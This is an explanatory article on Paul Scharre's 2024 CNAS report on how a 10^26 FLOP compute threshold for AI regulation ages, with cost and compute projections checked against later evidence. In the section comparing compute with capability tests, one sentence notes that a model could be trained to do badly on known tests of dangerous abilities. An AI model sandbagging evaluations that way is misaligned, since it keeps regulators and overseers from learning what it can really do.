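# The CNAS report "Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation" (2024) and how compute thresholds age

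## The report and the 10^26 rule it examined

Training a large artificial intelligence (AI) model takes an enormous number of calculations, and since 2023 governments have used that number to sort models for regulation. A compute threshold is a rule that applies a legal duty to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre examined how a threshold of 10^26 operations would hold up as computing grew cheaper and training methods improved. He focused on frontier models, which are among the most capable and compute-intensive of their time. His examples from early 2024 were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

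The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a national security research institute in Washington, and Scharre was then its executive vice president and director of studies. Earlier, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense under the Bush and Obama administrations, he led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. He later wrote two books on AI and military power. CNAS published the report on March 13, 2024, with funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The institute takes no policy positions, so the report's views are Scharre's alone.

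Scharre took his growth rates, and his estimates of how much compute GPT-4 used and what it cost, largely from Epoch, a research group that keeps a database of more than 500 notable machine learning systems going back to 1950. Several of the researchers whose trend studies he used also commented on his drafts. He acknowledges relying on this work, but an error in Epoch's growth rates would affect every projection he makes. His starting point is also uncertain, because Epoch had to estimate GPT-4's training compute from outside the company. Its figure of 2.1 × 10^25 operations has a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25.

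### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(b)(i) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. A company that trained a model above that threshold would have to give the federal government information about the model, its potential hazards and its safety testing. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The 10^26 threshold was interim, and the Secretary of Commerce could update it.

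According to Scharre, the administration chose 10^26 operations because it wanted a number higher than any publicly known model had reached, and 10^26 was about five times the estimate for GPT-4. In his account, the threshold was not based on a known hazard, and the capabilities and risks of models beyond it were "entirely unknown" at the time. He cites no White House document for this reading, though the figures are consistent with it. The margin was thin, however. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch estimated that its training used 8 × 10^25 operations, with a 95 percent interval extending to 2 × 10^26. A model above the threshold may therefore have existed within weeks of the order. A threshold chosen this way also doesn't measure danger, and it starts to become outdated with the next large training run.

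The details of the reporting duty were still unsettled in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring developers to report on current and planned training, the results of red-teaming (tests in which evaluators probe a model for flaws), and the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, and Executive Order 14179 opened a review of everything agencies had done under it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article first published in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, traces this history alongside that of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. The Act has its own fixed threshold of 10^25, so Scharre's question about how such numbers age still applies even though the American order that prompted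 it has been revoked.

### What the rule counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, though the order also counted integer operations. A FLOP count is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The law journal article compares the count to the distance a car has traveled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

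According to leaked accounts, GPT-4 was trained on a cluster of about 25,000 chips. If each chip carried out 10^14 useful operations per second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would have performed roughly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The same cluster would need about 460 days to reach 10^26, and a developer who wanted to get there sooner would need more chips or better ones.

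The industry has no standard yet for which compute to include in the total. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a large, broad body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and later refinements such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Under the EU's law, the total includes compute used for everything a developer does to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

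Three further terms describe how the meaning of a fixed count changes over time.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP per second per dollar. Scharre uses an estimate that it doubles every 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $50 million in 2.1 years and $25 million in 4.2 years. The run would still use the same number of operations, so it would stay on the same side of any threshold while more developers could afford it.

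Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Scharre assumes that this efficiency doubles every 8.4 months for large language models. At that rate, performance that initially requires 10^26 FLOP would require 5 × 10^25 after 8.4 months and about 10^25 after 28 months. A 10^26 threshold would cover the initial model but miss the two later models that perform equally well.

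Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, which for Scharre is 2022. He projects a frontier run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP for 2024, roughly ten times GPT-4. On his assumptions, training methods would by then be about seven times as efficient as in 2022, which brings the effective compute to 1.6 × 10^27, or about 80 times GPT-4. Effective compute is useful for thinking about progress but harder to write into law than the raw training compute used in the executive order, because calculating it requires a measure of performance and researchers have not agreed on one.

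### Why regulators wanted a compute trigger

The idea was circulating before the order. Among other proposals, Scharre cites *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which suggested, as one option, treating any broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. He also cites Senate testimony by Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and by Jeff Alstott, another RAND official, whose list of six federal actions began with one on large computing clusters that could train powerful AI.

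Scharre had ties to people behind these proposals. Markus Anderljung was affiliated with CNAS and commented on Scharre's drafts, and he and his co-authors thank Scharre for feedback on their own paper. Scharre's report is best read as a test of the idea by someone already close to it.

Regulators who want safeguards in place during training have to know which models are covered before those models exist, when nobody can test their capabilities. A compute threshold makes this possible because developers plan their compute in advance, for technical and financial reasons, and can say beforehand whether a run will cross the threshold. Outsiders can also check the figure afterwards, at least in principle, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour.

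A compute threshold is of little use unless compute is related to what models can do. The link rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's error on test data falls smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and compute. Scharre draws on a 2023 analysis by David Owen of Epoch, who found that average scores across a broad set of language tasks rise fairly predictably with scale, while scores on individual tasks vary a great deal. This variation is a problem for a regulator worried about biological weapons, who cares about a particular ability rather than an average. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

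Some researchers think such jumps result from how tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement will look like a sudden leap. Anderljung and colleagues accept that this happens but doubt that it resolves much, because all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If they are right, regulators can use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to predict what they will find.

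The remaining argument is cost. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone, and Scharre's estimate for early 2024 is about $155 million. A developer that can spend that much can presumably afford the reporting. University groups and small companies fall far below the line and can be certain of it, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted a clear blanket exemption for models under a figure such as 10^26. A lower line would have covered many more developers. By the law journal article's count, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time of writing.

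An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. This is closer to the actual concern, and the journal article treats capability tests as a necessary complement to compute. But the tests have serious drawbacks as a first filter. Thorough tests are expensive, evaluators have no standard method, and two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities, whereas it is much harder to use less compute without losing some performance.

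Anderljung and colleagues, however, had no definite recommendation on how to define the models to be covered, and they pointed out that a fixed number of FLOP would yield more capable models as algorithms improved. Scharre also notes that compute is only an input and that capabilities cause the harm, but developers and regulators cannot reliably foresee capabilities at the frontier. He therefore defends compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny. A trigger can be fairly rough, which suited the order's main duty, reporting. If a reporting rule catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork. Under a licensing regime, the same error could delay a product, so such a rough proxy would be harder to justify.

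### Six questions and two findings

The threshold was only one of Scharre's concerns, and he gives it about three pages near the end of the report. His wider aim was to show policymakers how trends in cost and compute would affect who can build powerful models. He set out six questions, which in plain words are these:

1. If current trends continue, how quickly will the compute and cost of frontier training grow, and how quickly will effective compute grow?
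2. How far can compute rise before the bill exceeds what private companies are able to spend, and when would that happen?
3. What happens to the growth of compute if chips stop improving?
4. How soon does a given level of capability become cheap enough for many others to reach?
5. How much more would training cost for those who cannot obtain newer chips, such as Chinese laboratories under US export controls?
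6. How well would a compute threshold work for frontier models as hardware and algorithms improve?

The fourth question concerns what Scharre calls proliferation, the spread of a given level of capability to more actors as the cost of reaching it falls. This trend works against the first two, because rising costs at the frontier leave fewer companies able to compete there, while falling costs behind it let more developers reach the leaders' earlier capabilities. Scharre does not try to resolve the resulting policy dilemma of how to keep models open to beneficial uses while restricting harmful ones. He argues that governments should build a regulatory framework early, because if they wait for concrete harms, they will almost certainly act too late.

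"Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation" bases its two headline findings on recent growth rates, projected forward within limits on spending and hardware. By the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers could be training frontier models with about 1,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. With algorithmic progress included, the effective compute could be about one million times GPT-4's. Neither figure depends on a fundamental breakthrough in AI science or chip design, or on government money, since companies the size of today's largest technology firms could pay for the training themselves.

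Scharre presents these as projections of current trends, not predictions. The second figure, a millionfold rise in effective compute, does not mean that a model would be a million times as capable. Scharre declines to say what such a system could do, although he blurs this distinction in his conclusion by referring to "one million times the performance of GPT-4". The first figure, a thousand times GPT-4's training compute, is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The executive order's threshold was five times the compute of the best-known model in October 2023, but within roughly a decade it would be some 200 times below the frontier.

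## How the report projects compute and cost, and how the projections have fared

Scharre's projections start from GPT-4 in 2022, the year OpenAI finished training it, and extend recent growth rates forward. They require an estimate of GPT-4's compute and four other numbers.

| Input | Best estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | doubles every 7.0 months | 5.7 to 8.6 months (95%) |
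| Price-performance of machine learning chips | doubles every 25.2 months | 19 to 35 months (95%) |
| Algorithmic efficiency of large language models | doubles every 8.4 months | 5.3 to 13 months (95%) |
| Cost of GPT-4's final training run | $50 million | $30 million to $90 million (90%) |

The compute rate comes from 47 large models trained between 2015 and 2023, and the price-performance rate from 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023. Neither sample is large. The $50 million covers only the final training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put GPT-4's cost at $100 million, which may include earlier experiments.

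The table omits the growth rate of training costs because developers rarely publish what they spend. Scharre derives it from the first two rows. Compute grows when developers spend more and when better chips provide more computing per dollar, so subtracting the improvement in chips from the growth in compute gives the growth in spending. In doublings per month, that is 1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 0.103, or one doubling of cost every 9.7 months. Combining the errors in the two inputs gives a range of 7.3 to 13.5 months.

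The projection for 2024 assumes that compute doubles every 7.0 months, or 24/7.0 = 3.4 times in two years. That multiplies GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by about 10.8, giving 2.3 × 10^26. Cost doubles every 9.7 months, or 24/9.7 = 2.5 times in two years, so it rises about 5.6-fold, from $50 million to about $280 million. The rest of the growth in compute comes from chips that provide about 1.9 times as much compute per dollar.

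Scharre's projection starts from GPT-4, which he notes used about ten times as much compute as the median trend for large models at the time. The projection therefore follows the most expensive model of each year rather than a typical one. If GPT-4 was also far ahead of where the frontier would normally have been, the projection will be too high even if its growth rate is right.

### Slower spending and slower chips

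The straight projection for 2030 is a training run that uses 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP and costs $50 billion. By 2036 the cost reaches $8 trillion, about a third of the 2022 gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. Scharre does not expect this to happen. He assumes that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff justified it, based on capital budgets such as Meta's $32 billion and Amazon's $59 billion in 2022. In his view, only major governments have managed spending on a larger scale. The Apollo program cost about $25 billion a year at its peak, in 2022 dollars.

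Scharre's second projection therefore slows both sources of growth. The doubling time for cost starts at 9.7 months and lengthens by 1.5 months every year, a figure he calls arbitrary. The projection also assumes that chips improve more slowly from 2027 and stop improving by 2035, based on an estimate of when transistors will approach the size of a single silicon atom. He presents this as one plausible scenario, not a forecast.

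| Year | Cost, straight | Compute, straight (FLOP) | Cost, slowed | Compute, slowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 2.3 × 10^26 | $220 million | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 8.0 × 10^27 | $1.2 billion | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 2.8 × 10^29 | $4.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| 2033 | $600 billion | 1.0 × 10^31 | $12 billion | 8.1 × 10^28 |
| 2036 | $8 trillion | 3.5 × 10^32 | $30 billion | 2.1 × 10^29 |

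In 2030 the two projections differ about fifteenfold in compute. Lower spending accounts for most of the gap, a factor of eleven or twelve, because chip progress has only just begun to slow by then. The 2030 result therefore depends heavily on the arbitrary assumption about how quickly the doubling time lengthens. A frontier run that year would cost $16 billion if the doubling time lengthened by half a month each year, and $2 billion if it lengthened by 2.5 months. The headline finding changes less, with compute reaching 1,000 times GPT-4's level in 2028 on the straight projection and around 2030 on the slowed one.

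Algorithmic progress raises projected effective compute well above these figures, to about 40 million times GPT-4's level in 2030 on the straight projection and 3 million times on the slowed one. Scharre assumes algorithms keep improving at full speed even when growth in spending and chip performance slows, but concedes this may be wrong. Researchers short of compute might put more effort into algorithms. But if they find better methods mainly by running large experiments, algorithmic progress would slow along with compute.

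The headline of the CNAS press release (2024) turned the millionfold figure into a stronger claim, that AI models would become "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030", although the text below correctly referred to effective computing power. Scharre's projections do not support the headline, because under the scaling laws each further doubling of effective compute reduces error by less than the one before. His loose reference to GPT-4's "performance" in the report's conclusion may have encouraged the confusion.

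### Why the growth rates matter most

If GPT-4 cost $100 million instead of $50 million, every later cost on the straight projection doubles, and developers reach any given level of spending 9.7 months earlier. That error stays at a factor of two, while an error in the growth rate compounds. A frontier run in 2030 costs $7 billion at the slow end of Scharre's range and $450 billion at the fast end. The uncertainty looks smaller when expressed in dates, because growth is fast even at the slow end. Frontier runs pass 10^28 FLOP between 2027 and 2029, and their cost reaches $20 billion between 2027 and 2032.

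Scharre summarizes two earlier extrapolations that show how such projections can go wrong. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Ryan Carey (2018) used a nearly identical rate and a starting cost of $10 million to calculate that training would reach the limit of private spending, which he put at $20 billion, in 2021 or 2022. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) used the 3.4-month rate and found that a run would cost more than the GDP of the United States by May 2027 at the latest.

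GPT-4's final run in 2022 cost about $50 million, about 1/400 of Carey's private limit. Carey, Lohn and Musser extended the trend to show that it could not last. They were right, but growth slowed long before any company ran out of money, and a later study of 98 models put the doubling time at about six months. A spending ceiling is therefore a poor way to predict when a trend will end, and Scharre's 7.0-month doubling time could also prove temporary.

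### How capabilities get cheaper

The same rates determine how fast a given capability spreads. Better algorithms halve the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance every 8.4 months, and better chips halve it every 25.2 months. Together they halve it every 6.3 months (1/8.4 + 1/25.2 = 1/6.3). Over five years the cost falls about 700-fold, which Scharre rounds to 1,000. At this rate, a model equal to GPT-4 would cost $50 million to train in 2022, $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. The cost of a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP falls much more slowly, from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029, because better algorithms don't make a fixed amount of compute cheaper.

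Cheaper training helps models proliferate because it makes it more likely that someone who can afford to train a model will also release it openly. Others can then use the model without training their own. Scharre counts 14 months between GPT-3 and an open equivalent, and seven months between GPT-3.5 and its open equivalent.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided a test of the projections in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that training the V3 model took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The model's size and training data imply roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed close to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Scharre's rates imply a sevenfold saving in compute by 2024 and a cost of $4 million, so the result fits his projection well.

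The $5.6 million figure is the rental price of one training run. It excludes salaries, the purchase of the cluster, DeepSeek's earlier research, and the trial runs it used to compare designs and data. Scharre's $50 million figure for GPT-4 is just as narrow, so comparing the two is reasonable, but a newcomer could not have built either model for the stated sum.

Another reason to doubt that costs fall so quickly for everyone is that some improvements may help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A GPT-4 equivalent costing $250,000 in 2026 would have to be trained with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If many gains appear only at larger scales,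 a run of that size would fall short of GPT-4, and capabilities would spread to small developers more slowly than the 6.3-month figure implies.

Scharre also considers developers cut off from new chips, chiefly Chinese laboratories under American export controls. He assumes the controls work perfectly and leave these developers with chips from 2020. Keeping up with the frontier then costs them nearly four times as much as it costs their rivals in 2024, and about ten times as much by 2027. They still benefit from better algorithms, and he calculates that a GPT-4 equivalent would cost them $7 million by 2024. DeepSeek is an imperfect test of this case because it used the H800, a newer chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first round of controls and that Washington banned in October 2023.

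Scharre's arithmetic for these developers is inconsistent. His $7 million figure starts from $50 million, but elsewhere he starts restricted developers at $100 million because old chips double their costs. That would give about $14 million. He also projects that the cost of matching a 2026 frontier model will fall from $10 billion to $50 million in four years, and attributes the whole decline to algorithms. But a 200-fold drop in that time requires costs to halve every 6.3 months, a rate that includes chip improvements these developers cannot get. With algorithmic improvements alone, costs would halve every 8.4 months and fall only to about $190 million. His broader conclusion, that these developers would trail the frontier by two to three years, still holds after this correction as long as they can match the frontier developer's original budget.

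### The projections against later evidence

Epoch AI, formerly called Epoch, has raised its estimate of compute growth. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold a year. Scharre's doubling time of 7.0 months amounts to 3.3-fold a year, which now looks too low. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. In its study of frontier training compute, Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3-fold a year, the same as Scharre's.

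The largest known training run is below Scharre's straight projection, although a faster trend should have put it above. Epoch AI lists that run as xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For 2025, the straight projection implies roughly 7 × 10^26 and interpolating his slowed projection gives a little over 4 × 10^26, so Grok 4 is between the two. The most likely explanation is the starting point, since a steep trend that begins below GPT-4 can take years to catch up with a flatter one that begins at GPT-4. For 2026, the straight projection gives 2.4 × 10^27, about five times Grok 4's compute. Developers now disclose so little that one of them may have trained such a model without outsiders knowing.

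Other constraints could slow compute growth before money does. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, about a third of the growth since 2020 came from longer training runs, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Once durations stop rising, growth would drop to around Scharre's rate or a little below it unless developers expanded their clusters faster. Chip supply could also limit growth, since the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the compute used in frontier runs keeps growing fivefold a year, each year's largest run will need roughly twice the share of new chips that the last one did, or less if runs also get longer.

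Scharre discussed a shortage of training data but chose not to model it. He compared the growth of language datasets, which doubled every 16.4 months, with that of compute, which doubled every 7.0 months. Data doesn't need to grow as fast as compute, because compute depends on model size multiplied by the amount of data, and the research he cites recommends increasing the two equally. Data therefore needs to double only every 14 months, so the mismatch is smaller than the two growth rates suggest.

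Training costs have also risen faster than Scharre assumed. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found a doubling time of eight months, shorter than his 9.7 but still within his range. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, from June 2024, put compute growth at four- to fivefold a year. If costs doubled every eight months over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys must have doubled roughly every 15 to 24 months, somewhat faster than Scharre's 25.2. The two trends come from different sets of models, so this is weak evidence that chips have become cheaper faster than he expected.

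Scharre's ceiling on spending has held up less well than any of his growth rates, though he allowed that revenue from AI might raise it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. It also estimates the capital cost of a single data center, which Amazon and Anthropic are developing at New Carlisle, at $35 billion. These sums also pay for experiments and for serving customers, however, and no one has reported a training run costing close to $40 billion. On Scharre's straight projection, the largest run of 2026 would cost $1.5 billion. A shortage of money clearly doesn't explain why the largest known run falls below the projected line, and the case for slowing his cost projection this early looks weak.

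Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest input to check. Epoch AI's June 2024 range for its doubling time, 5 to 14 months, is nearly the same as Scharre's and adds little independent support. More recent figures cover the price of using models. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices are dropping faster than those of any earlier transformative technology. Scharre's projected training costs fall less than fourfold a year. But running costs also depend on how efficiently a company serves its customers, so their steep fall does not show that training costs have fallen as fast.

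*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, uses OpenAI's records to compare the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Scharre assumes constant growth in effective compute, which should produce gradually shrinking improvements. Effective compute therefore seems to have grown far faster in 2026 than in the years before, at least at OpenAI.

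It is disputed whether this is a new trend. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. The timing fits this explanation, since the break falls close to a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in similar terms. If gw is right, the average since 2022 is a better guide to the future than the slope since February. gw presents this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

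The loss figures cover less than Scharre's effective compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss alone also can't distinguish better algorithms from larger runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks greater compute efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Anthropic's compute use also suggests that efficiency matters. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), the company stated when it released its loss figures that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. Scharre's millionfold rise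 in effective compute could therefore arrive with much less raw compute than he projected.

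## Raise the threshold, lower it or hold it

Scharre made two calculations about the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Both start in early 2024, when he expected the first model to cross it at a cost of about $155 million for the final training run. One considers hardware alone and gives the falling cost of a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP. The other adds better training methods and gives the cost of matching the 2024 model's performance, which falls to around $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028. His growth rates produce these figures:

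| Year | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run | Compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 10^26 FLOP | $155 million |
| 2026 | $80 million | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | $11 million |
| 2028 | $41 million | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | $800,000 |
| 2029 | $30 million | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | $200,000 |

Scharre's own estimate for 2028 is 10^24 FLOP, half the figure in the table. At his rate of algorithmic progress, a hundredfold saving in compute takes about four years and eight months, so that estimate fits the end of 2028 better than the beginning. The difference hardly matters for a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Across his whole range for algorithmic progress, the compute needed after four years is between 2 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold.

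Cheaper chips bring more developers over a fixed threshold, but better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute than the threshold. Suppose that in 2028 a company has $41 million and wants the best model it can train. That budget buys a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule applies, although the same money would have bought only about a quarter of that compute in 2024. A small laboratory that wants only the abilities of the 2024 model can spend $800,000 and use a fiftieth of the threshold compute.

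A fixed threshold therefore becomes looser when measured by capability. On Scharre's assumptions, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2029 would perform as well as one trained with 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP using 2024 methods. The weakest model the rule covers would then be far more capable than the weakest it covered at the start.

The $155 million figure is less certain than Scharre's 95 percent interval of $135 million to $170 million suggests. He derives the figure from GPT-4's cost, which could have been anywhere between $30 million and $90 million. That range alone would spread the estimate from about $93 million to $280 million. As a rough check, 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $170 million in late 2024 at the price per operation implied by DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model.

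Scharre's date for the first model to pass the executive order's threshold was probably too early. In the summer of 2024, Salvador wrote in *Certified Safe* that no model had yet done so. Scharre had cautioned that the timing would depend on the chips and plans of the few laboratories able to attempt a training run that large.

### How many developers a fixed threshold would affect

Although costs are falling, Scharre expects a training run at the 10^26 threshold to keep costing tens of millions of dollars until the end of the decade. He infers that if the threshold stayed unchanged, the group of developers affected "likely would be relatively small", though he doesn't say how small.

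This conclusion holds despite most of the uncertainty in Scharre's starting cost. A 10^26 run would cost about $18 million in 2029 if GPT-4 cost $30 million, and about $54 million if GPT-4 cost $90 million. Faster progress in chips would matter more. If price-performance doubled every 15 months, the fast end of what the cost evidence since 2024 suggests, the run would cost about $10 million in 2029, and many well-funded startups could afford it. Even at Scharre's slower rate, the cost falls to about $6 million by 2034. A fixed threshold might eventually cover many developers, but he does not predict this for the 2020s.

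His conclusion also applies only to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At his rates, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth as much, or about $8 million in 2026 and $3 million in 2029, so it doesn't show that a threshold at that lower level would affect few developers.

Scharre writes that few actors could train a model at the threshold if laboratories could not openly release the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Open release changes who can use a model more than who can afford to train one. It still matters for regulation, because someone who downloads a model gets its capabilities without doing any training that a compute threshold would cover.

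Covering too many developers would be a bigger problem under a licensing system such as the one Salvador proposes, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A developer would need a regulator's authorization before starting a training run above some large compute threshold, and the two would then agree on tests the model had to pass before release. Salvador expects the system to cover few models because dangerous capabilities require large investments. But one of the five main challenges he lists is that a compute threshold may not filter out safe models well.

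### Three courses and what they assume

Scharre leaves open whether to raise, lower or hold the threshold, because the right course depends on how dangerous models trained with 10^26 FLOP turn out to be. He expected developers' reports to the government to help answer that question, so that later regulators could choose with better information. The reporting requirement ended with the executive order in January 2025.

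Raising the threshold would preserve its original purpose of covering models whose abilities nobody yet knows. Suppose developers have since trained many models near the current threshold, and evaluators have tested them thoroughly without finding serious dangers. Developers would then spend money reporting on similar models, and the government would learn little from the reports. With a higher threshold, regulators could concentrate on the models they understand least.

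Raising the threshold means assuming that the older capabilities are harmless or that society has learned to protect itself against them. If that is wrong, the change would exempt dangerous models from oversight just as they became cheap to train.

Regulators would also have to decide how far to raise the threshold. If Congress had used Scharre's straight projection in 2024 to write a schedule of increases into law, the threshold for 2026 would be 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about five times the compute of the largest known training run, so the law might not apply to anyone. A threshold set relative to the largest run so far would avoid this mistake, but regulators would have to know how much compute that run used, and developers now publish very little about the compute they use. Some reporting requirement would have to remain in place just to keep the threshold up to date.

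Lowering the threshold makes sense if models at 10^26 FLOP prove dangerous. Scharre's example is a model that enables the development of biological weapons. To keep covering models with that ability as training methods improved, the threshold would have to fall about 2.7-fold a year. It would reach 10^25 FLOP by the middle of 2026 and 2 × 10^24 by early 2028. If it stayed at 10^26, a developer could by then train such a model for less than $1 million without telling the government.

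Each reduction in the threshold also covers more harmless models. A version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, dealt with this problem by adding a performance test. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would escape the bill only if its developer did not expect it to match the performance of a 2024 model above that line. A developer could also claim an exemption by determining that its model was unable to cause massive harm and sending its reasoning to a new state office. The bill could therefore cover capable models trained with less compute without a new threshold every year. But developers had to predict how a model would perform, which is the kind of judgment a compute threshold is supposed to make unnecessary.

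Lowering the threshold also does little to contain dangerous models if a developer has already released an equally dangerous one openly, because regulating new training runs will not remove the copies that people have downloaded. Scharre calls this the worst case and argues that rules on compute would work better alongside rules on trained models, such as export controls.

Scharre gives an argument for holding the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. He projects that frontier models will be trained with 10^28 FLOP by the late 2020s. Matching one of them with only 10^26 FLOP would require training methods a hundred times as efficient, which he estimates would take about five years to develop. Until roughly 2033, then, a developer trying to match a 2028 frontier model would still have to report its training run. If regulators had raised the threshold to 10^28, a rival could match the model without reporting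 after only a slight improvement in methods.

This argument works only if the capabilities that most need watching lie well above those of a 10^26 model in 2024, and if society can tolerate weaker models falling below the threshold. The delay must also be long enough to be useful. Across Scharre's range for algorithmic progress, a hundredfold gain takes from about three years to more than seven.

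Evidence from 2026 weakens the argument. OpenAI's pretraining results suggest that effective compute has recently grown much faster than before, and if better algorithms explain most of this, the delay will be shorter. A more serious problem is that Anthropic says most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold gives regulators five years only if a capability first appears at 10^28 FLOP. If it first appears at 10^26, any improvement in methods will reduce the compute it needs to below the threshold.

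Scharre also suggests that holding the threshold could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. A duty to report would not do this by itself, because a developer could report a model and then release it openly. The government would also need some power over release.

### The 2026 dispute over a 10^25 threshold

Congress now faces the same choice, with a lower threshold. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators, and the government would have some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. These requirements go well beyond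 the reporting in Biden's order.

Anthropic says its criteria reflect "our current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". They are therefore supposed to track danger, whereas Biden's threshold was a response to ignorance. The framework gives no test results to justify a threshold of 10^25, which is also the figure in the EU's AI Act. That figure happens to be almost exactly where a threshold set at 10^26 in early 2024 would be by June 2026 if it were lowered at Scharre's rates to keep covering the same capability. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall further. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a capability-based threshold may eventually make sense.

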